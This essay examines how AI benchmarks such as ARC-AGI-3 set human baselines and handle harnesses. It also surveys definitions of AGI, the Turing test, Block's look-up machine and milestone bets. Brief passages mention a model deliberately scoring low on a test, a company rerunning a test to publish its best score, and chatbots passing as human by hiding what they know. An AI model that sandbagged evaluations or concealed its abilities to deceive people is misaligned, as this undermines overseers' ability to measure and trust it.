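ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and gave them three public games to work from. It then tested their harnesses on all the public games. In a version of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. In another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without that harness. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying moves that people made.

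*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the grid and send moves, because otherwise no harness could have taken it to 97.1 per cent. The score of 0 per cent was therefore not a maximum, and the model could do much of what the game required when it had the right help. The paper also concludes that hand-built harnesses do not carry over from games their builders have seen to games they have not. This conclusion is less certain than the first, because neither game is among the three that the paper names as the researchers' targets, so the harness may have suited one kind of game and not another.

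ARC Prize decided to base its official scores on models with no harness built for the benchmark. Each model received the same short instructions, and its visible reply carried over to its next turn. OpenAI argued that this put its models at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its earlier replies but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own service, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent.

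ARC Prize later adopted both kinds of test. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. Its provider adapter also uses the model maker's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider adapter.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the maker's own memory features |
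|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra did before each move. Across six levels of effort, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The model also used about half as much text with the adapter on the games it solved both ways, presumably because it no longer had to work out the same things again. These results make it hard to regard 62.7 per cent as the model's real level, because it can work out how to play nearly every game when it can remember its own reasoning.

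The argument for the standard harness is that it treats all models alike. People new to ARC Prize's testing centre manage without a briefing, strategy or tools. If a model succeeds because people wrote instructions for it, its score partly reflects their work, and the benchmark is supposed to measure the model. ARC Prize also expects that a machine with general ability would not need special arrangements. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that Astra's record score relied on software that rival developers cannot use.

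The argument for the adapter is that no test measures a model on its own, because someone always has to choose what it can see and remember. The standard harness is one such choice, and it suits models that put more of their reasoning in visible notes. A person in the testing centre keeps their memory from one move to the next, so it seems fair to let a model do the same. Anyone who pays for the model gets the same features, so a score measured without them describes a product that few people use.

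Chollet's distinction is the most useful answer so far. He rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its users. This rules out the Duke harness and the replayed moves, but allows retained reasoning. It also suggests testing software on games that its builders have never seen, where it should help just as much if it contains no knowledge of particular games. GPT-6 Astra's adapter passes this test, because the 99.9 per cent score comes from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

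The distinction gets harder to apply over time, because techniques that start in the harness are later built into the model. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that researchers tried on GPT-3. OpenAI then trained its o1 model to reason this way without prompting, and this is now treated as the model's own ability. Chollet and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which a company called Poetiq wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in software that drafts an answer, checks it and revises it. The score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31 to 54 per cent, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. If Google built the same loop into its next model, the gain would count as the model's own. It makes more sense to report the score for the whole system, for example "Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software at $31 a puzzle", than to argue about how much of it belongs to the model.

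It also matters which result a company chooses to publish. Live Science reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6 per cent, and that the published version gave 99.9 per cent. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed such shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions in search of the best score. ARC Prize's results contain both numbers, with 98.6 per cent at the highest level of effort and 99.9 at a lower one, so the announcement probably switched to the best of six results. The 1.3-point difference matters little here, but the best of several runs is partly due to luck, and a company that tries hundreds of setups can raise its score by much more.

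Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, up from its predecessor's 7.8, and part of that rise may also come from the kind of preparation that Ning suspected in Opus 5. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61, on an index that combines many benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 may measure an ability that those benchmarks miss, or much of the gain may have been specific to games like these. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar games.

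A system may also perform below its ability on a test if its training has given it a reason to score low, and changing the harness would not necessarily fix this.

### What has to be true for a score to count as a limit

People usually treat a high score as a minimum, assuming that a model scoring 90 per cent on a reasoning test can reason at least that well. This inference depends on several assumptions. The model must not have trained on the questions or close copies of them, and it must have no easier way to get the answers than by using the ability. The questions must be a fair sample of the problems the test is meant to cover. The published result must be typical of the system, not the best of many attempts. Anyone who quotes the score must also define the system to include the same software the testers included.

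A low score shows the upper limit of a system's ability only if several assumptions hold. The system must have been able to take in the questions, return its answers, keep the information it needed from one step to the next, and work on the problem for as long as more time would help. It must also have been trying to do well. And the test's makers must not have picked the questions because similar systems get them wrong.

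Researchers can check a system's ability more easily with test questions than with open conjectures, because they can write new questions, hide them, repeat the test and publish every run. A proof of an open conjecture cannot have been in the training data, so it shows that the system could prove that theorem. But companies have little reason to publish failures, so the proof doesn't show how often the system fails on other conjectures.

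A maximum is much harder to establish because nobody can try every harness. Macphail's hypothesis was similarly hard to refute because nobody could try every way of motivating a goldfish. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent was the best official score of its time, yet changing just two settings multiplied it by five.

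## Human samples and how a human level is fixed

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where 100 per cent represents a human standard. Setting such a standard means deciding which people to test, under what conditions, and how to combine their very different results into one number. ARC Prize has published its decisions in unusual detail, and it changed an important one less than three weeks after launch.

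### The people in the testing centre

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game the person finished. Participants saw each game only once and got no more information about it than the AI models did. Nobody mentioned AI or ARC Prize to them. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the number of participants at 486. It adds that each tried about nine games and that testers asked them to finish up after 20 minutes on any one game.

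These conditions affect the standard. Players earned a bonus for finishing a game, so they had no financial reason to save moves, although the scoring depends on how many moves they made. They had no scratch pad. ARC Prize also excluded sessions from a few people who raced through the games and abandoned the hard ones, because they seemed to have misunderstood the payment. That was reasonable, but it removes some poor results from the human side of the comparison. The players varied in age, education and occupation, but all of them could spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize itself calls its panels small and uncontrolled.

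About ten people tried each ARC Prize game. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Otherwise, the developers revised or dropped it. The developers tested 414 candidates to get the final 135. Humanity's Last Exam used model performance instead, keeping only questions that leading models got wrong.

The rule is lenient. Even if only one person in ten could finish a game, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it. A game that failed could also be revised and resubmitted.

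Human results vary widely across the 25 public games. All 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Overall, players finished 145 of the 342 recorded attempts, or 42 per cent. Those who did not finish also got further in some games than in others. At least 10 of the 14 players on bp35 completed six or more of its nine levels, while 5 of the 12 on sp80 completed one or none of its six.

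### From moves to a score

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the system's moves with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline moves / system's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the system needs 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1 per cent. A system that needs 20 moves scores 25 per cent. Without the squaring, a system that took twice as many moves as a person would score 50 per cent, which is too generous according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

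The 1 per cent example would not arise on the official leaderboard under the rules in *ARC-AGI-3*. Running a leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a system on any level where it has used five times the baseline number of moves. With a baseline of 10, a system that finishes in 50 moves scores 4 per cent, and one that would have needed 51 scores zero.

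Later levels count more because the first is a tutorial that a system may pass by luck. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. A system that completes only the first four can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7 per cent, however few moves it makes.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of moves among testers. This excluded a single exceptional run but still set a high standard. On 14 April, ARC Prize replaced it with the median number of moves among players who completed the level.

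The main reason was luck. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing it. A player who guessed wrong could not match the second-best tester, however well they reasoned afterwards. ARC Prize also raised a system's maximum score on one level from 100 to 115 per cent. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would have scored less than 100 per cent for the game.

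Suppose ten people try the last level of a game and four complete it, in 30, 40, 60 and 90 moves. The old baseline would be 40. The new one is 60, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies the upper of the two middle results when the number of players is even. A system that needs 80 moves would score 25 per cent against the old baseline and 56 per cent against the new one. ARC Prize put the overall effect of its changes at only about half a percentage point. However, AI systems completed so few levels that spring that almost any baseline would have left their scores near zero.

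The six people in this example who failed the level do not affect either baseline. The median therefore describes a typical successful player, even on hard levels that most players fail.

### Why the average person scores 48 per cent

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records of play to estimate that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

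Both can be true, because the first shows that the games are not impossible and the second shows how well people do on them. In a pub quiz, at least two people in the room might know the answer to each question, while the average person gets half of the questions right.

The scoring formula widens the gap. Someone who finishes three of five levels in exactly the baseline number of moves scores 40 per cent. Someone who finishes all five but takes a quarter more moves than the baseline on each level scores 64 per cent. Since fewer than half of the attempts reached the end, one would expect an average of about 48 per cent. In an internet forum comment, *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 had made a rougher estimate from graphs, placing the human average between 40 and 80 per cent.

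momom2 called ARC Prize's comparison of humans at 100 per cent with AI below 1 per cent "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis because it gives the result you want. This seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and the players' moves, and the gap at launch was enormous even if the human figure was 48. But the comparison was misleading. The human figure was the share of games that at least two people had finished, while the AI figure also depended on how many moves the system made.

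The difference became important once models improved. OpenAI's figure of 38.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the public games, as did the human average. The official set-up gave the model 13.3 per cent on those games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones. With human level set at 100 per cent, OpenAI's figure put the model well under halfway there, but it was less than ten points below the average tester. Two months later the choice of benchmark hardly mattered, because GPT-6 Astra beat the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels.

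The average person would probably score below 48 per cent on the hidden games, which ARC Prize made harder for people as well as for machines.

### Levels of AGI

ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of ability. Other researchers have tried to define a human level for intelligence as a whole, and they chose different people for the comparison.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called Levels of AGI. It separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many kinds of task it can do). Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives Deep Blue as an example of a strong but narrow system and suggests that GPT-2, an early language model, was general but weak.

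The performance levels are based on percentiles of people skilled at the task. A competent system matches the 50th percentile, an expert system matches the 90th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. To be competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

Todd defends the choice of skilled people by arguing that employers do not hire at random. A program that translates contracts better than most people is not much use if most people cannot translate contracts at all. But hardly any individual would qualify as competent across a wide range of skilled work. An average surgeon, for example, is probably a poor translator and tax accountant. The framework's human level therefore describes the abilities of a workforce rather than those of one person.

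*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality instead. At the highest degree, a system can do every cognitive task a human can. Todd thinks both scales are continuous and any line across them is ultimately arbitrary.

A 2025 update of Levels of AGI rated the best systems of the time as "emerging", one level below competent. Todd agreed, partly because models still could not finish a Pokémon game that children can. That example is out of date, because GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a Pokémon game by July 2026, according to OpenAI. But finishing one game does not make a model competent on a wide range of tasks.

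### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The standard is meant to be one that a single person could meet, and it explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all educated people.

To turn this into a test, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from a century of the factor analysis Spearman began. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities, such as scanning a space or remembering pairs of things, below those. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and adapted tasks from human intelligence tests.

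| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These are still the only official scores, as the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no later model in August 2026. The 57 per cent therefore describes a system from before models proved famous conjectures or finished ARC-AGI-3. Others can make their own estimates because Hendrycks and colleagues published task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

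Few well-educated adults would meet the standard this definition sets. Sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of the Guardian Council in Iran and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and the mathematics includes calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not merely someone with a degree. Google DeepMind's framework, published the following year by Burnell and colleagues, includes the Hendrycks definition among earlier efforts that lacked robust comparisons with human performance. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline, by contrast, comes from people who played the games.

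The total can also mislead. A system that scores 90 per cent could still be unable to store new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores, although newspapers and rival companies will prefer a single figure.

### A profile instead of a number

Burnell and colleagues score a system separately on each of their ten faculties and give no total. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms.

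The human sample consists of adults with a secondary education, chosen to cover a wide range of people who have the knowledge that everyday adult life requires. They would get the same instructions and tools as the machine and answer in the same format.

No actual system has a profile yet, and the three in the proposal are invented examples. Burnell and colleagues point out that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests that exist are public, so models may have trained on them.

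The two frameworks treat memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues followed the human theory and made working memory, storage and retrieval three of their ten abilities. GPT-5 lost 22 points on these three, just over half of its total loss. Hendrycks and colleagues also call some common remedies "capability contortions" that disguise a weakness, such as giving a model a very large working memory to make up for its inability to store anything permanently. Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They think the distinction between short-term and long-term memory may be peculiar to human brains.

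An assistant might never change after training but keep a complete, searchable diary of every conversation. Burnell and colleagues would test the assistant together with its diary, and it might outperform nearly everyone on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat the diary as a workaround. The software around a model raises the same problem, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has an awkward consequence: a person would count as more intelligent with a calculator. They also warn that tools can blur what a test measures, since a system that can search the internet does not need to remember any history, and they think the use of tools should be decided separately for each test.

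### Who would reach human level

| Standard | People it uses | What counts as human level |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public who completed the level | As few moves as their median, on every level |
| Levels of AGI | People skilled at each task | The 50th percentile on a wide range of tasks, for "competent" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An imagined well-educated adult | Full marks on ten abilities |
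| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample with upper secondary education | No single level; a percentile for each of ten faculties |

One way to compare these standards is by how well an ordinary person would meet them. The average tester scored about half marks on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Most people lack the skills for most skilled jobs, so they would not count as competent under Levels of AGI. Few could name the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule.

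Most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that does as matching at least half of their sample, but a person who is above the median on one faculty may be below it on another. If scores followed bell curves and correlated with one another at 0.5, roughly as human mental tests do, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If they did not correlate at all, it would be one in 1,024.

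A machine could therefore fall short of all these standards and still be more capable than most people. Such high standards can be appropriate, since someone deciding whether to replace a team of accountants should compare the machine with skilled accountants, not with the public. But newspaper reports about whether a system has reached "human level" rarely mention which people it was compared with.

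*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how someone who wants to announce AGI can exploit this vagueness. If a definition requires a system to beat humans at most tasks without specifying the humans or the tasks, the announcer can choose a weak group of people and add or remove tasks afterwards. All four standards in the table limit this by naming or at least describing the people, but their designers still choose the tasks.

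### Whether people should be the yardstick

Even a carefully chosen human sample may be a poor benchmark, because the abilities of one species may not mark any special point on the scale of possible intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level" a sociological comparison rather than a criterion. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to count or how to combine them. A representative person would still not be general in any formal sense, since people fail at large sums that are easy for a machine.

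A reader of Todd's article raised a related problem about tools. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without them, and more again with a computer, so the human level depends on which tools the examiner allows.

Benchmarks based on human performance also miss abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention that some machines perceive the world through lidar, which measures distances with laser light and has no human equivalent. Human percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that beat everyone. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar limit because it caps the score for a level at 115 per cent. Without the cap, a system that needs half as many moves as the baseline would score 400 per cent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition that takes only humanity as its goal cannot claim to be general, and cites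 Legg and Hutter's view that human intelligence is "far too limited" a target.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests asking which parts of human competence a machine copies, extends or bypasses. In reading, for example, a person has to see the letters on a page, but a language model bypasses this step because it receives text directly. Burnell and colleagues require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as someone reading it, but this difference means that the human and machine tests are not quite the same task.

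Researchers usually reply that they have nothing else to use. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and ARC Prize calls people "our only proof point". Anyone asking which abilities general intelligence requires has to start from the one undisputed case. Testing a real sample of people also partly answers Buckner's criticism of animal research, that people judge other minds against an inflated idea of their own.

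This is a good reason to choose tasks by studying people, but a weaker reason to draw the line at the human median. The median may be a convenient reference point without marking any change in intelligence. Newton similarly marked blood heat on his thermometer because everyone could use their own body as a reference, although water doesn't change state at that temperature.

Todd also defends the line by its consequences. He argues that a machine with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool, whereas one that could do almost everything a person does could act on its own, join the workforce in huge numbers and carry out its own research. If that is right, something important does happen at around human level, but the level in question is that of skilled people, since a machine as good at chemistry as the average adult would not replace any chemists. The change may not require much generality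 either. Todd accepts that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that this alone might greatly speed up progress.

In a concession to the critics, Burnell and colleagues think it likely that "some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant" to artificial systems, and that such systems will have cognitive processes that people lack. They do not say which aspects, but their definitions suggest some candidates. They describe attention as critical for a system with limited cognitive resources, and forgetting as important for efficient storage. A machine with ample computing power and storage might need less of both.

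This is in tension with their rule that a score below the human median on any single faculty is a significant weakness. They have theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in real tasks, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show that it does. If a machine scored in the bottom tenth of people on attention and still ran a busy control room without mistakes, it would be sensible to conclude that the human scale was wrong for that machine.

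## Milestone tests that were set, passed and replaced

Testing a representative sample of adults is expensive, and most people who have argued about machine intelligence have used a simpler test. They named one task, such as holding a conversation or winning at chess, and expected any machine that could do it to be intelligent. Machines have now done several of these tasks. After each success, many researchers concluded that the task had not required much intelligence, and critics accused them of changing the standard after machines had met it.

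### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the conversation game now called the Turing test. He thought it absurd to answer the original question by looking at how people normally use the words "machine" and "think", because that would mean deciding it by something like an opinion poll. On BBC radio in 1952, he said that whether a machine could pass the test was not the same question as whether machines think, but seemed near enough.

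Turing also predicted that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Most later accounts of the test use a harder standard, in which the computer passes only if interrogators are right no more than 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

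Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games with 284 participants, some of them students and others paid online volunteers. In each game an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games the researchers told the language model to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

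| Program | Interrogators who took it for the human | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing the character | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

The two models playing the character passed by the usual standard, and GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was human more often than the real people did. Four of the six versions met the standard in Turing's forecast, 25 years after the date he predicted.

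GPT-4.5 was the same model with and without the character, so the jump from 36 to 73 per cent came mostly from its manner, although a cleverer player might have invented a character without being told to. The interrogators also made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the style of the writing. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from people who noticed that a witness did not know something "any AI should know", so a machine does better at this game if it hides what it knows. Turing seems to have expected this. As Loukides (2022) points out in *The Problem with Intelligence*, the machine in Turing's examples hesitates, gets some answers wrong and says that it is no good at poetry.

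Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its instructions. French had recommended odd questions in 1990, but few interrogators tried them. Jones and Bergen say the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. That matters for jobs and fraud, whether or not the machine is intelligent.

### A machine that looks up its answers

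In the 1981 philosophy article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued that a machine could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. If "intelligent" just means able to pass the test, then the test cannot be wrong. Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test had the same fault. But human judges can be wrong. They may reject an intelligent machine because its answers sound mechanical, or accept an unintelligent one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

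Block therefore considered a definition that doesn't depend on a judge, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He then described a machine that has this capacity for conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers write down and store every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are sensible. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the same words and types the next line. Each time the person replies, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again types the next line. Block concluded that all the intelligence in the machine's answers belongs to its programmers.

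Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could choose from only a million remarks at each turn, ten turns would require 10^60 stored conversations, which is several billion for every atom in the Earth. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because a definition has to be right about every case it covers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

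This does not mean that an intelligent system has to work as people do. Block imagined us meeting Martians, trading with them and enjoying their films, then discovering that their psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thought that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be crude chauvinism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the look-up machine is unintelligent but argues that its use of language shows this, rather than its inner workings.

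Block's argument shows that the Turing test fails as a definition of intelligence, but it does less to weaken the test as evidence of intelligence. A real program that talks sensibly for an hour must be producing its answers more efficiently than Block's machine does. Researchers need experiments like those on contamination and changed questions to find out how.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs meant to solve problems as people do, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter similarly guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The mathematician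 Claude Shannon had been more careful in 1950, writing that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could not talk about poetry or any other subject. People mostly took Shannon's second option and narrowed their concept of thinking. Hofstadter had already done so in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not.

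Deep Blue's victory showed that chess can be played well without other human abilities, such as learning a language or planning a journey. For centuries, everyone who played it well had been a person with those abilities too, so nobody could tell how many of them the game required.

### Signals from other planets

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence cannot test it directly. Since 1960, when Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars, they have mostly looked for signals that no known natural process produces. This is a test for technology, which they chose because a telescope might detect a transmitter many light years away, but no instrument could detect thought at that distance.

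Loukides can't think of another useful definition of intelligence for the purpose, but points out that humans have met this one for only about 100 years. Isaac Newton would have failed it, and so would anything living under the ice of Saturn's moon Titan, however clever. Silence from a planet is therefore very poor evidence that nothing intelligent lives there.

Astronomers have also had to make their criteria for detecting intelligence stricter. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a research student at Cambridge, found radio pulses that repeated every 1.3 seconds, and her team half-jokingly called the source LGM-1, for "little green men". A few weeks later she found a second source in a different part of the sky. Two civilisations were unlikely to be signalling in the same odd way, and astronomers soon worked out that the pulses came from spinning neutron stars, the collapsed remains of much larger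 stars. After that, a regular pulse was no longer a promising sign of intelligence.

### Tests for a general machine

Most proposed tests for AGI are attempts to name something that a specialised program like Deep Blue could not do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Ben Goertzel suggested a test in which a robot would enrol at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which would measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

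Working in a stranger's kitchen is a good test of whether a machine can cope with unfamiliar surroundings, but it also requires hands, which aren't necessary for intelligence. A degree is evidence that a person can learn over several years, but it would be weaker evidence about a language model, which would already have seen most of the syllabus in training. Nilsson's test has no pass mark, so it can track progress but can't show when the goal has been reached.

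In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set a more elaborate test. In it, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed that success would be strong evidence of generality, and that ten entirely separate systems would not count.

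Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage four of the ten tasks in their bet: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing a short biography without inventing anything, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two tasks need an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief that cites no imaginary cases, and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. The other four are at the limit of what anyone can do: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. They left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want progress in robotics to decide the bet.

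A system that could do everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do would still have to complete two of the last four tasks. One reader commented that few people could write a prizewinning book or make a Nobel-level discovery, so these tasks verge on a test for superintelligence.

This bar is higher than the one Marcus (2022) proposed when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet. That bet required three tasks out of five, and four of the five are on the later list. A system that could follow a film, write the code and translate the proofs would have met the earlier bar but done only three of the eight tasks the later one requires.

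OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, sets an economic benchmark for AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition doesn't require a theory of the mind, but the result depends on what people will pay for. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects in Information Age that the definition puts economic productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgement, and asks why economic value should mark the threshold. The value of a task can also fall because machines do it better. Offices once paid people to do sums all day but stopped when calculators outperformed them, so beating people at sums no longer counts towards the criterion.

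The definition also had legal consequences, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test was exact enough for a contract, but a company could earn as much without AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* made the company's remaining payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that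 the clause no longer applied.

### The dispute of September 2026

According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made a fuller case in *Nature* in February 2026, as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

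Chen and colleagues accept that no test draws a bright line, but think we can still recognise clear cases, such as a person on one side and a pocket calculator on the other. They argue that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, and that there was by then more evidence of this kind for language models than we ask of most individuals. Some object that a model has no body, and they reply that we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it spoke to us by radio. Others object that a model has no goals of its own, and they compare it to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when someone asked.

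Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, pointed out that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later call it anthropocentric to expect abilities that involve the body. The alien on the radio may be intelligent without meeting that definition.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised Block's look-up machine in the same comments, and argued that knowing a speaker is human is proper evidence about how the speaker produces the answers. He compared this to buying fruit, where a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, unless the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Maudlin also thinks language models show that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and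 colleagues deny.

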